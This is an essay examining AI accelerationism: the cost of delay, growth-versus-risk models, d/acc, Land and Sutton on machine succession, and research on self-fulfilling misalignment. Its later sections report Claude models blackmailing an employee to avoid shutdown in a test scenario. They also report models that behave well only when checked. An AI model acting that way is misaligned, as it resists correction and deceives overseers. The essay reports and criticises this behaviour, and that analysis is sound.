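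Andreessen credits growth for almost everything that has made life better. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology, and he thinks only technology can keep it growing indefinitely. He lists troubles that inventions relieved, such as hunger, cold and epidemics, and expects inventions to solve the rest. He also trusts markets to keep technology useful, because a company that can't attract customers has to change or close. He is most severe about AI, writing that any slowdown will cost lives and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

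History supports much of this. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before age five, and now about four in a hundred do. Growth paid for many of the sewers, hospitals and laboratories that reduced these deaths. But VentureBeat summarised Andreessen as believing that progress powered by free markets will "invariably" improve society, and the record is less uniform. American refineries, for example, took most of the lead out of petrol only after regulators began to limit it.

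### What does a year's delay cost?

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion alive. If an advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to 62 million deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by one point. If AI would save only one dying person in ten, the delay would lead to about 6 million deaths, and lowering the risk by less than a tenth of a point would make up for them.

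This calculation shows that Andreessen has to count the deaths on both sides. It does not show that delay is right, because a delay may not reduce the risk at all.

The individual's point of view gives a more striking result. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could raise that to 1,000 by curing disease and ageing. It might also kill everyone, with probability *p*. Launching it improves the person's life expectancy if

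(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > 40

which holds for any risk below 96 percent. But the choice here is between launching now and never launching. Waiting is also possible. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today, five years of safety research would cut it to 10 percent, and 1 percent of people die each year in the meantime. Launching now gives an average of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 years. After five years 95.1 percent of people are still alive, so waiting gives 0.951 × 0.9 × 1,000, or about 856, plus the few years they live before the launch.

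Waiting is better here because the safety research lowers the risk. If five years of research cut the risk only from 20 to 17 percent, launching at once would be better. Waiting would also lose its advantage if the death rate were 2.5 percent a year instead of 1, because the five-year wait would then give about 799 years, which is no better than launching now.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose essay on containing dangerous inventions alarmed bayeslord, now makes the most careful case for moving fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without an operation but might die during it. He rejects the claim that building superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette, because people who don't play roulette are safe.

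His basic calculation resembles the one above but uses 1,400 years instead of 1,000. People would live that long on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The acceptable risk then rises to 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Ignoring a small term, his equation implies that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

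*rP* > *m*(1 − *P*)

Here *P* is the current risk, *r* is the proportion of that risk that safety research removes in a year, and *m* is the proportion of people who die in a year. The left side is the gain in safety from waiting, and the right side is the loss from people dying before they can benefit from a successful launch. Bostrom finds that very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting removes little risk, and that very fast research does too because the risk soon falls so low that further waiting gains little. In his model, long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research progresses at a moderate rate. For most of his settings, the best delay is less than ten years.

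His choice of *m*, the annual death rate, pushes the answer toward speed. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, as if people of every age were equally likely to die. But most deaths come late in life, and fewer than 1 percent of people die in any given year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every five years, his equation gives an optimal wait of about two years at his death rate and about eight at 1 percent.

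Bostrom sums up the advice from his more detailed models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, because researchers can then study the real system and use it as an assistant. So he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Regular safety tests improve the result if people are willing to postpone the launch when a system fails.

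Bostrom also explains why people might reasonably disagree. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and the poor have less to lose, so all of them have more reason to want an early launch than someone young and comfortable. Many people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When he allows for this kind of caution, the best delay gets longer, though not dramatically.

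Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Research might move to less cooperative countries, governments might keep the powers they acquired to enforce the pause, and unused computing power might cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended. He says his results do not by themselves support any policy.

The largest gap in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people alive now. Someone who would be born in 2200 loses nothing from a five-year delay, but would never be born if humanity went extinct. In a preface to an online version, Bostrom says he had planned to ask which timing minimises existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but set the question aside. In 2003 he had argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk.

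Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from faster AI development than most people. He thinks the race toward superintelligence reduces his chance of reaching 65.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered the other half of Andreessen's case, the benefits of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year people use it, and asks when they should stop.

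Americans value an extra year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less. Jones shows that they should keep using the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that limit is 10. If the risk were 2 percent, the limit would be 5, which is below the present ratio, so they should never start.

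The answer also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio rises slowly and reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If extra money loses value somewhat faster, as economists often assume, the ratio reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. In that case they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

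Jones also worked out the largest one-off risk worth taking for an AI that changes growth permanently:

| How quickly extra money loses value | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes people infinitely rich at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the bottom two rows, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify far more, because people are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another. Andreessen's claim that AI will save lives is therefore a much better reason to take risks than his claim that it will make people rich. But Jones assumes a large gain in the last column, where the yearly death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and life expectancy doubles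 to 200 years.

He calls the yearly extinction risks he used "completely made up", so the table does not estimate what is safe. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower all the figures.

Jones asks whether to use a dangerous AI, but not whether to wait until it is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post for effective altruists. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it miss the best answers. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice under some of his assumptions.

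### Can speed make the world safer?

Both Jones and Bostrom accept that faster AI may be more dangerous, and ask how much danger the benefits justify. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, question whether speed increases danger. They point out that halting technological development is safe only if present technology is safe. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a world that kept them forever without improving its safeguards would eventually have a nuclear war.

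In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk of catastrophe. If a society must spend 50 years at a stage where the risk is 1 percent a year before it becomes safe, its chance of surviving that stage is about 61 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 percent. People also tend to spend more on safety as they get richer, so growth can lead them to take more care sooner. They call the resulting rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

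They set two limits on the conclusion. The world must already be on course to become safer, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. And all the technologies that affect the risk must speed up together. They illustrate this with a world in which dangerous technology grows while safeguards improve on a fixed schedule. If *t* is the number of years from now, the yearly risk is proportional to

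(1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2)

where *k* measures how fast the dangerous technology grows. When *k* is 0.5, the risk falls fast enough for people to have a chance of surviving forever. When *k* is 1.5, it falls too slowly and catastrophe becomes certain. Making only the dangerous technology faster can therefore turn a world that might survive into one that cannot.

The second limit matters most for AI. If a company starts building stronger models twice as fast, safety research, laws and defences against engineered viruses will not automatically advance twice as fast. Some of the danger may also come from the act of building. If the risky moment is the day a company first switches on a system that nobody understands, reaching that day in two years instead of ten leaves less time to prepare without shortening the exposure.

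Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider this kind of risk. Doing dangerous experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk if each one is equally risky whenever people do it, but it adds risk if running many at once makes each one more dangerous. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but it leaves open whether AI is now advancing faster than the safest rate.

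Admirers have turned the result into a more general case for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, concludes that civilisation is already falling off a cliff and "the only direction that reduces impact is forward". The newsletter Faster, please! concluded that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, though it also reported Jones's more cautious findings. Neither conclusion follows from the result. If the best speed is above zero, stopping is a mistake, but so is going faster than the best speed.

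### What would a slowdown buy?

Slowing AI helps only if people use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model of one AI company around this idea. The model covers the period from when the company's AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan takes the probability of catastrophe during that time, 75 percent, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

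Gan compares this with a company that spends its first year doing only safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only about two-thirds as productive as Gan expects. Customers receive nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have had from AI services. If the research is as productive as he expects, starting with seven and a half months of safety research instead of a year also lowers the probability to 8 percent, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value.

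If safety research achieves nothing, however, a rule that forces the company to develop its AI more slowly raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this mechanism. An early pause can still reduce risk in Gan's model, since the company has more computers afterwards and hurries through the most dangerous stages. He warns that the pause might instead increase risk if haste itself is dangerous.

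Gan calls his magnitudes judgments, not estimates, and they depend heavily on how long development takes. If it took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the policy that costs 13 percent would cost 43 percent. His most useful finding is that people need to measure how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Nobody knows that number, and it largely determines whether a slowdown is worth it.

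A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), calculates that a leader can pause for at most about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. The paper assumes that the follower could catch up in a year, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Whether rivals, above all China, would overtake a country that paused is a separate policy dispute.

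### Can markets steer AI?

Andreessen's trust in markets is hardest to defend where a mistake could kill people who never bought the product. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion can gain $10 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and the early release carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The company can lose at most its whole value, so its expected loss is $5 billion, and its shareholders gain on average. If each of 8 billion lives is worth just $1 million, the expected loss to the world is $80 trillion. If everyone died, no one could sue the company or take their business elsewhere.

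Real managers care about staying alive too, and few would describe their choice this way. But competition discourages caution, since a company that waits may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that the danger from AGI depends on market structure, scarce resources and institutions as well as on the technology, because these affect how companies divide their effort between speed and safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculated that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on AI safety, and judged present efforts insufficient.

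O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that effective accelerationists put "blind faith" in markets to guide technology and neglect the need for new social institutions. In their view, an economy that pursues endless growth will train its AI systems to pursue it too. They would treat AI as a commons, limit total resource use, and prefer AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own.

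Their criticism of markets is stronger than their case against growth. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, richer societies will spend more on safety, and a country that stopped growing might lose that extra spending. A government seeking military power could also build reckless AI without any profit motive. The example of the $500 billion company supports a narrower remedy, such as a rule that no one may release a dangerous model before an independent test. Companies could still compete to make the safest useful product.

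Even if regulators know too little, as Verdon objects, there is still a gap between what the company stands to lose and what everyone else does. Andreessen denies that his programme is political. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is right on this point, because leaving the direction of AI to markets is a political choice about who decides.

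### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of Andreessen's optimism but thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he proposed d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack and that don't require everyone to trust a central authority.

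Economists and philosophers use the term "differential technological development" for changing the order in which inventions arrive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be "quite valuable" if AI is about to transform the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research.

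Buterin's examples include ventilation, lamps that kill airborne germs, and tests that find new diseases in sewage. If each person with a new virus infects 1.5 others on average, the outbreak grows. If cleaner air prevents 40 percent of those infections, each case leads to only 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. Cleaner air works whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and nobody has to identify the virus first. For computers, he recommends software that people can mathematically prove correct. For public debate, he likes Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on X only when users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful.

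The main objection is that attack and defence often use the same technology. In 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had taken a program for finding new medicines, which normally avoided poisonous molecules, and changed it to look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A program that finds weaknesses in software likewise helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

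This objection applies only partly to Buterin's proposal, because some technologies clearly favour either attack or defence. An air filter, for example, is of little use as a weapon. For other technologies, it can help to give defenders access first. If the makers of an operating system can use a new bug-finding program three months before anyone else, they can repair many weaknesses before attackers learn of them. But someone has to control access during those months, which conflicts with the wish to decentralize. Powerful AI models that anyone can download pose a similar problem. They prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous.

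Paying for defensive technologies is another difficulty. An office owner who installs better air filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the office whom its workers would otherwise have infected. Private owners will therefore buy too few, and governments or donors will have to pay for the rest. They will also have to decide which technologies count as defensive, and they may get this wrong.

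Defence may also come too late. Air filters and proven software would make it harder for an AI, or a person using one, to cause a disaster, but they might not stop a system much more capable than its opponents. In a second essay, "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), Buterin responded to this problem by suggesting that the users, providers and developers of AI be legally liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

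Buterin sketched how this might work. Large AI chips would need new electronic signatures every week from three international bodies. Each signature would apply to all the chips or none, so a government could not switch off its rivals' computers and keep its own running. But any one of the three bodies could halt all the chips by refusing to sign, so a plan he designed to avoid central control would depend on a few officials in an emergency.

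## Should people keep control of machine intelligence, or give way to it?

Buterin's plan for halting the world's AI chips assumes that people could stop advanced AI in an emergency and would be right to do so. Many accelerationists deny at least one of these assumptions. Some think people can't keep control of machine intelligence, and others think they shouldn't, because the machines will have a better claim to the future than we do. Land's writing usually mixes these views, but either could be true without the other.

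### Is there still time to decide?

Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism begins by arguing that faster change leaves people less time to think about it. People notice the acceleration, Land writes, but assume they will have as long as ever to consider it. A public debate about acceleration therefore starts "just in time to be too late". Rushed institutions stop deciding anything, and "events increasingly just happen". He compares the situation to a brake failure.

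Suppose a technology doubles in power every *T* years and a government needs *D* years to make a rule about it. When the rule takes effect, the technology is

2^(*D*/*T*)

times as powerful as the one that officials studied. If *D* is three years and the technology doubles every three years, it is twice as powerful. If it doubles every six months, it is 64 times as powerful. European legislators ran into this problem when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year and a half after the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose AI.

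But people can shorten *D* by deciding in advance. On 6 May 2010, computers trading American shares and futures drove prices down several percent within minutes. No regulator could have decided to pause trading in time, but a program the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already set up automatically paused trading in its main share-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered.

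People can also lengthen *T* by slowing the technology down. In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The next February about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions for each kind of experiment. Regulators relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than they had feared, and human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

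Governments have redirected technology too. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to end it. Companies switched to other chemicals.

None of these technologies was as profitable or as widely useful as AI. Few laboratories could combine DNA in 1974, and the chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Restraint can also fail, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. These cases show that people can sometimes slow or redirect a technology, but not how much harder that will be with AI.

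Land's argument can also be used against accelerationism. If fast change leaves people without time to think, they have a reason to slow it down.

### Can anyone steer the process?

Unconditional accelerationists think that nobody can keep control of machine intelligence. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) accepts the left's complaint that the position "lacks praxis", in the usual sense of political organising, but says that it does not oppose action in general and only asks people to acknowledge their limits. Xenogothic's *Fragment on the Event of “Unconditional Acceleration”* (2018) complains that readers of Deleuze and Guattari have assigned "far too much human agency" to the "we" who are supposed to accelerate the process.

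Critics often take this as advice to do nothing. Xenogothic rejected that reading in 2020, attributed "Do nothing" to Land, and preferred Deleuze's call to make yourself worthy of the process. Vincent Garton, who set out the position in 2017, thought people were free to pursue whatever they found good, as long as they understood that the world would bypass their decisions and that they would be serving ends other than their own.

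This is partly true. The ozone agreement did not slow capitalism, and people have bought more refrigerators since 1987 than before. But the agreement kept the ozone layer largely intact, which prevented many skin cancers. People can steer a particular outcome without steering the whole economy. Most disputes about controlling AI are also about particular outcomes, such as whether a company can switch off a system it has built. An unconditional accelerationist could answer that any such success was part of the process all along, but then no human achievement could count against the theory.

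### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

People who want to keep control of AI usually start from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human morality perfectly and never act on it. The thesis implies that developers can't rely on intelligence alone to give an AI good goals, but it doesn't predict which goals an AI will have.

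Some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI built to make paperclips cannot make them if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself, as well as to gather resources and become more efficient. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these tendencies in 2008, and Land calls them "Omohundro drives". In his post "Against Orthogonality" (2013), Land argues that they are the only real purposes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..." By hypertrophy he means overgrowth. People's taste for sugar, for example, began as a means of getting energy, but people now want sugar for its own sake. Land thinks the drive to become more intelligent will outgrow any other goal in the same way.

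The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes that sentence and finds it plausible as a history of human values. But that history does not support Land's conclusion. Sex and friendship helped human ancestors spread their genes, and people now want both even when they spread no genes, as when a couple uses contraception. Evolution turned useful sub-goals into many different final goals, of which curiosity is only one. A sub-goal also does not become final merely because it is useful. Someone who saves for twenty years to buy a house still spends the money on the house.

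Land also argues that a better mind would solve any problem better, so whatever we want, we should first want the better mind. That holds only if the mind works on our problems, and the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to doubt that it would. Land also reworks a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee, and Land treats refusing it as a refusal to trust thought. Yet Gandhi could think the matter through and still refuse, just as a mother could reasonably turn down a drug that might sharpen her mind but end her love for her children.

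### Would competition favour intelligence over every other goal?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a follower of Land, makes a more careful argument. It accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that such a machine would not last because rivals that wanted intelligence itself would beat it.

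Suppose two AI systems start at the same size. One puts everything it earns into becoming more capable and grows by 10 percent a year. The other spends part of its earnings on paperclips and grows by 9 percent. After 500 years the first is about 96 times as large. But a clever paperclip maximiser would foresee this and put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left. Until then it would also grow by 10 percent a year, so competition would not favour either system.

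The essayist answers that the waiting machine has a hidden disadvantage. As it learns more physics, it has to keep translating an everyday idea like "paperclip" into its new picture of the world, and to resist changing itself in ways that would make it more adaptable. There may be such a disadvantage, but it looks small, since a physicist who learns that a violin is mostly empty space can still want to play it.

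The essayist considers lock-in the opponents' strongest argument: a machine with a stupid goal needs to win only once if it can then suppress every rival. The essayist replies that keeping such control would demand endless intelligence. That is true, but the intelligence would still serve the stupid goal, such as making paperclips. A reader also pointed out that ants do very well without being clever, and that swarms of simple programs that copied themselves using few resources might beat a few brilliant ones.

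The essay lists findings that would count against it, such as models that grow more capable and keep exactly the goals that training gave them. Land's broader claims about capital lack such tests. Even if the essayist is right, there is good reason to keep control, because a machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would have uses for our land and electricity and, as the essay accepts, might not care whether we survived.

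So people who want to give way need a moral argument as well. According to Vincent Le, quoted in Science and Culture Today, Land thinks all we can contribute to the future is "to simply get out of the way". He dismisses concern for human health and happiness as "monkey business", and Pollack replies that he is "with the monkeys". Pollack starts from the same view of nature as Land but concludes that if the universe has no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, and he chooses those.

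### Would the successors feel anything?

Effective accelerationism's founders, who have no particular loyalty to biological life, predict in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that people will come to see attachment to human bodies as a mistake, like the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They add that if every species had feared its offshoots, we would not exist. That is true, but it shows only that the offshoots benefit. The species they replace may gain nothing, as the Neanderthals gained nothing from our success.

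The choice of body would matter much more if machines could not enjoy their lives, because a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would contain nobody for whom anything was good. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about these "zombie" intelligences, which they expect to lose out to conscious ones.

Competition selects for what a system does, so an unconscious machine that behaved exactly like a conscious one would do equally well. If any machine that behaves intelligently enough must be conscious, conscious machines would have no unconscious rivals of equal intelligence. The founders' argument therefore works only if unconscious machines can be intelligent but consciousness makes a system perform better. It may have done so for animals, but engineers can often get the same result by another route, as they did when they built aeroplanes that do not flap their wings. Chess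 programs already beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

### Succession and consent

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed present-day humans. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

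The second and third steps are plausible, but the first and fourth are weaker. Governments had no common view of how to run the world in 1987, but they still agreed to cut production of CFCs. The most intelligent people do not usually rule. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, did not decide where it was dropped. Sutton could answer that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be much wider than the gap between a physicist and a president. That may be true, but how much AI systems can own and decide will depend partly on laws and on what their makers allow.

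Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. In his view, the universe passed from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now producing designed minds. In a talk abstract in *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring, and warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand them power just because of that.

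Another weakness of the comparison with children is that parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to displace them while they are still alive. Many people might accept very different descendants in a thousand years and still object to machines that displaced them within ten years.

BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* quotes Sutton calling the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar". He counts calls to pause AI or align it with people's goals among the arguments for control, and recommends decentralised cooperation instead. But a person whom the state silences already has interests and a life of her own, whereas training gives an AI its goals in the first place. If developers don't choose those goals, someone or something else will determine them.

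In the podcast interview he also said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can consent only if they can also refuse, and refusing would require enough control to stop the change. People can consent for themselves, for example to having a computer implanted in their own brain, but they have no right to consent for their neighbours.

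### Do warnings about AI make it dangerous?

In the 2026 interview that Hsu released, Verdon accused people who warn of AI doom of helping to bring it about. The charge is a version of hyperstition, Land's name for an idea that helps to make itself true. This can happen when warnings about AI lead people to build it, a result that accelerationists can hardly object to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of AI doom, had interested many people in building advanced AI and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

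It could also work through the machines. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns this pattern might behave the same way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch and changing only the training text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and a second got the same text with most mentions of AI removed. Two others got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of computer-written documents, including news articles and film plots, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

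The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it serve the developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The rest tested whether any effect extended to other kinds of situations.

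| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples made little difference. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so scores of 45 and 51 percent show little preference. The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations.

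Commercial models go through further training to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues added a stage like this, the model that had read extra bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has seen more of it. However, adding the bad examples late in training produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and their test, choosing between two answers, is much simpler than acting in the world.

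Anthropic has tested the idea on its own models. In a fictional scenario, a model reads company emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its training data about AI, much of it science fiction. In a similar test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After they trained a model on documents about the company's written principles and on stories in which AI behaved admirably, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

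This does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. The researchers added good stories but never removed the bad ones, and a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as when medicine relieves a headache. Some reports overlooked the difference between remedy and cause. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company attributing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". In October 2026 Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an earlier article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

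Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed gaps in their own safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no tasks in which the model acted by itself. Training on examples of a model refusing temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent. The largest set of refusals reduced it to about 1 percent, and a much smaller set in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well.

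Verdon's charge therefore has some basis, since the text about AI that a model is trained on can influence how it behaves. That doesn't mean people should stop warning about AI. Removing nearly all talk of AI from the training text helped less than adding examples of AI behaving well, and many of those examples showed an AI considering a harmful act and rejecting it, which required describing the danger. If dark predictions do make models behave worse, the same concern applies to Land, whose predictions are among the darkest and who favors the machines.

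### When developers cannot be sure

Anthropic's research also shows how hard it is to check whether a model is safe. After the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it, and they cannot rule out that Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action in some untested situation. MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that standard safety training made a model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

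Accelerationists draw different conclusions from such difficulties. Land expected institutions to realise too late that they had lost control, and writes that colder accelerationists tend to laugh when people finally say that something must be done. In the discussion under the essay on selection pressure, one participant calls present attempts at alignment the largest risk other than a pause, especially if every big laboratory copies them, because they could lead to a "skynet" or to a boring future, which the participant considers worse. The worry about copying is sensible, since a mistake in a shared method would turn up in every model, but it is a reason for laboratories to try different methods and compare the results.

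Sutton would let many AI systems with different goals cooperate, though he admits that people often "suck" at cooperating. Verdon would spread AI among many owners and hold off on regulation until people understand the technology. Several systems might keep one another in check, provided that they do not share the same hidden fault. The market is less likely to catch a hidden fault than an obvious one. Drivers soon find out if a car has bad brakes and stop buying it, but an AI that behaves well whenever anyone is checking gives its customers no reason to switch.

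## How much does Silicon Valley owe to Nick Land?

In October 2025 Conrad Flynn, a writer and producer, said on Tucker Carlson's show, one of the most popular podcasts in the world, that Nick Land's ideas are "huge in Silicon Valley". He also said that many people in the AI industry hold occult beliefs and want to use AI to conjure demons. Other commentators have made similar claims about Land's influence without mentioning demons. According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy of Land's *Fanged Noumena*, and the people building our future are listening to him. The article gives no survey or sales figures to support this.

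Influence is hard to prove, because two people can reach the same opinion independently or get it from a common source. Showing that Silicon Valley follows Land would take evidence that its leaders believe or do something they would not have without him.

### Land's return to public notice

On the show, Carlson held up the "numogram", a diagram that Land and others in the Ccru drew in the late 1990s. Flynn described it as a means of contacting spirits called lemurs. The Financial Times and Tablet soon published long articles about Land, and Tablet called him the most important name in Silicon Valley that readers had never heard of. Marc Andreessen's firm also discussed him on its podcast (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, *Monitoring the Situation #3*, 2025). The episode's summary calls him Silicon Valley's favourite Dark Enlightenment philosopher, but the episode is subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?",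 which suggests that the hosts did not expect every listener to know.

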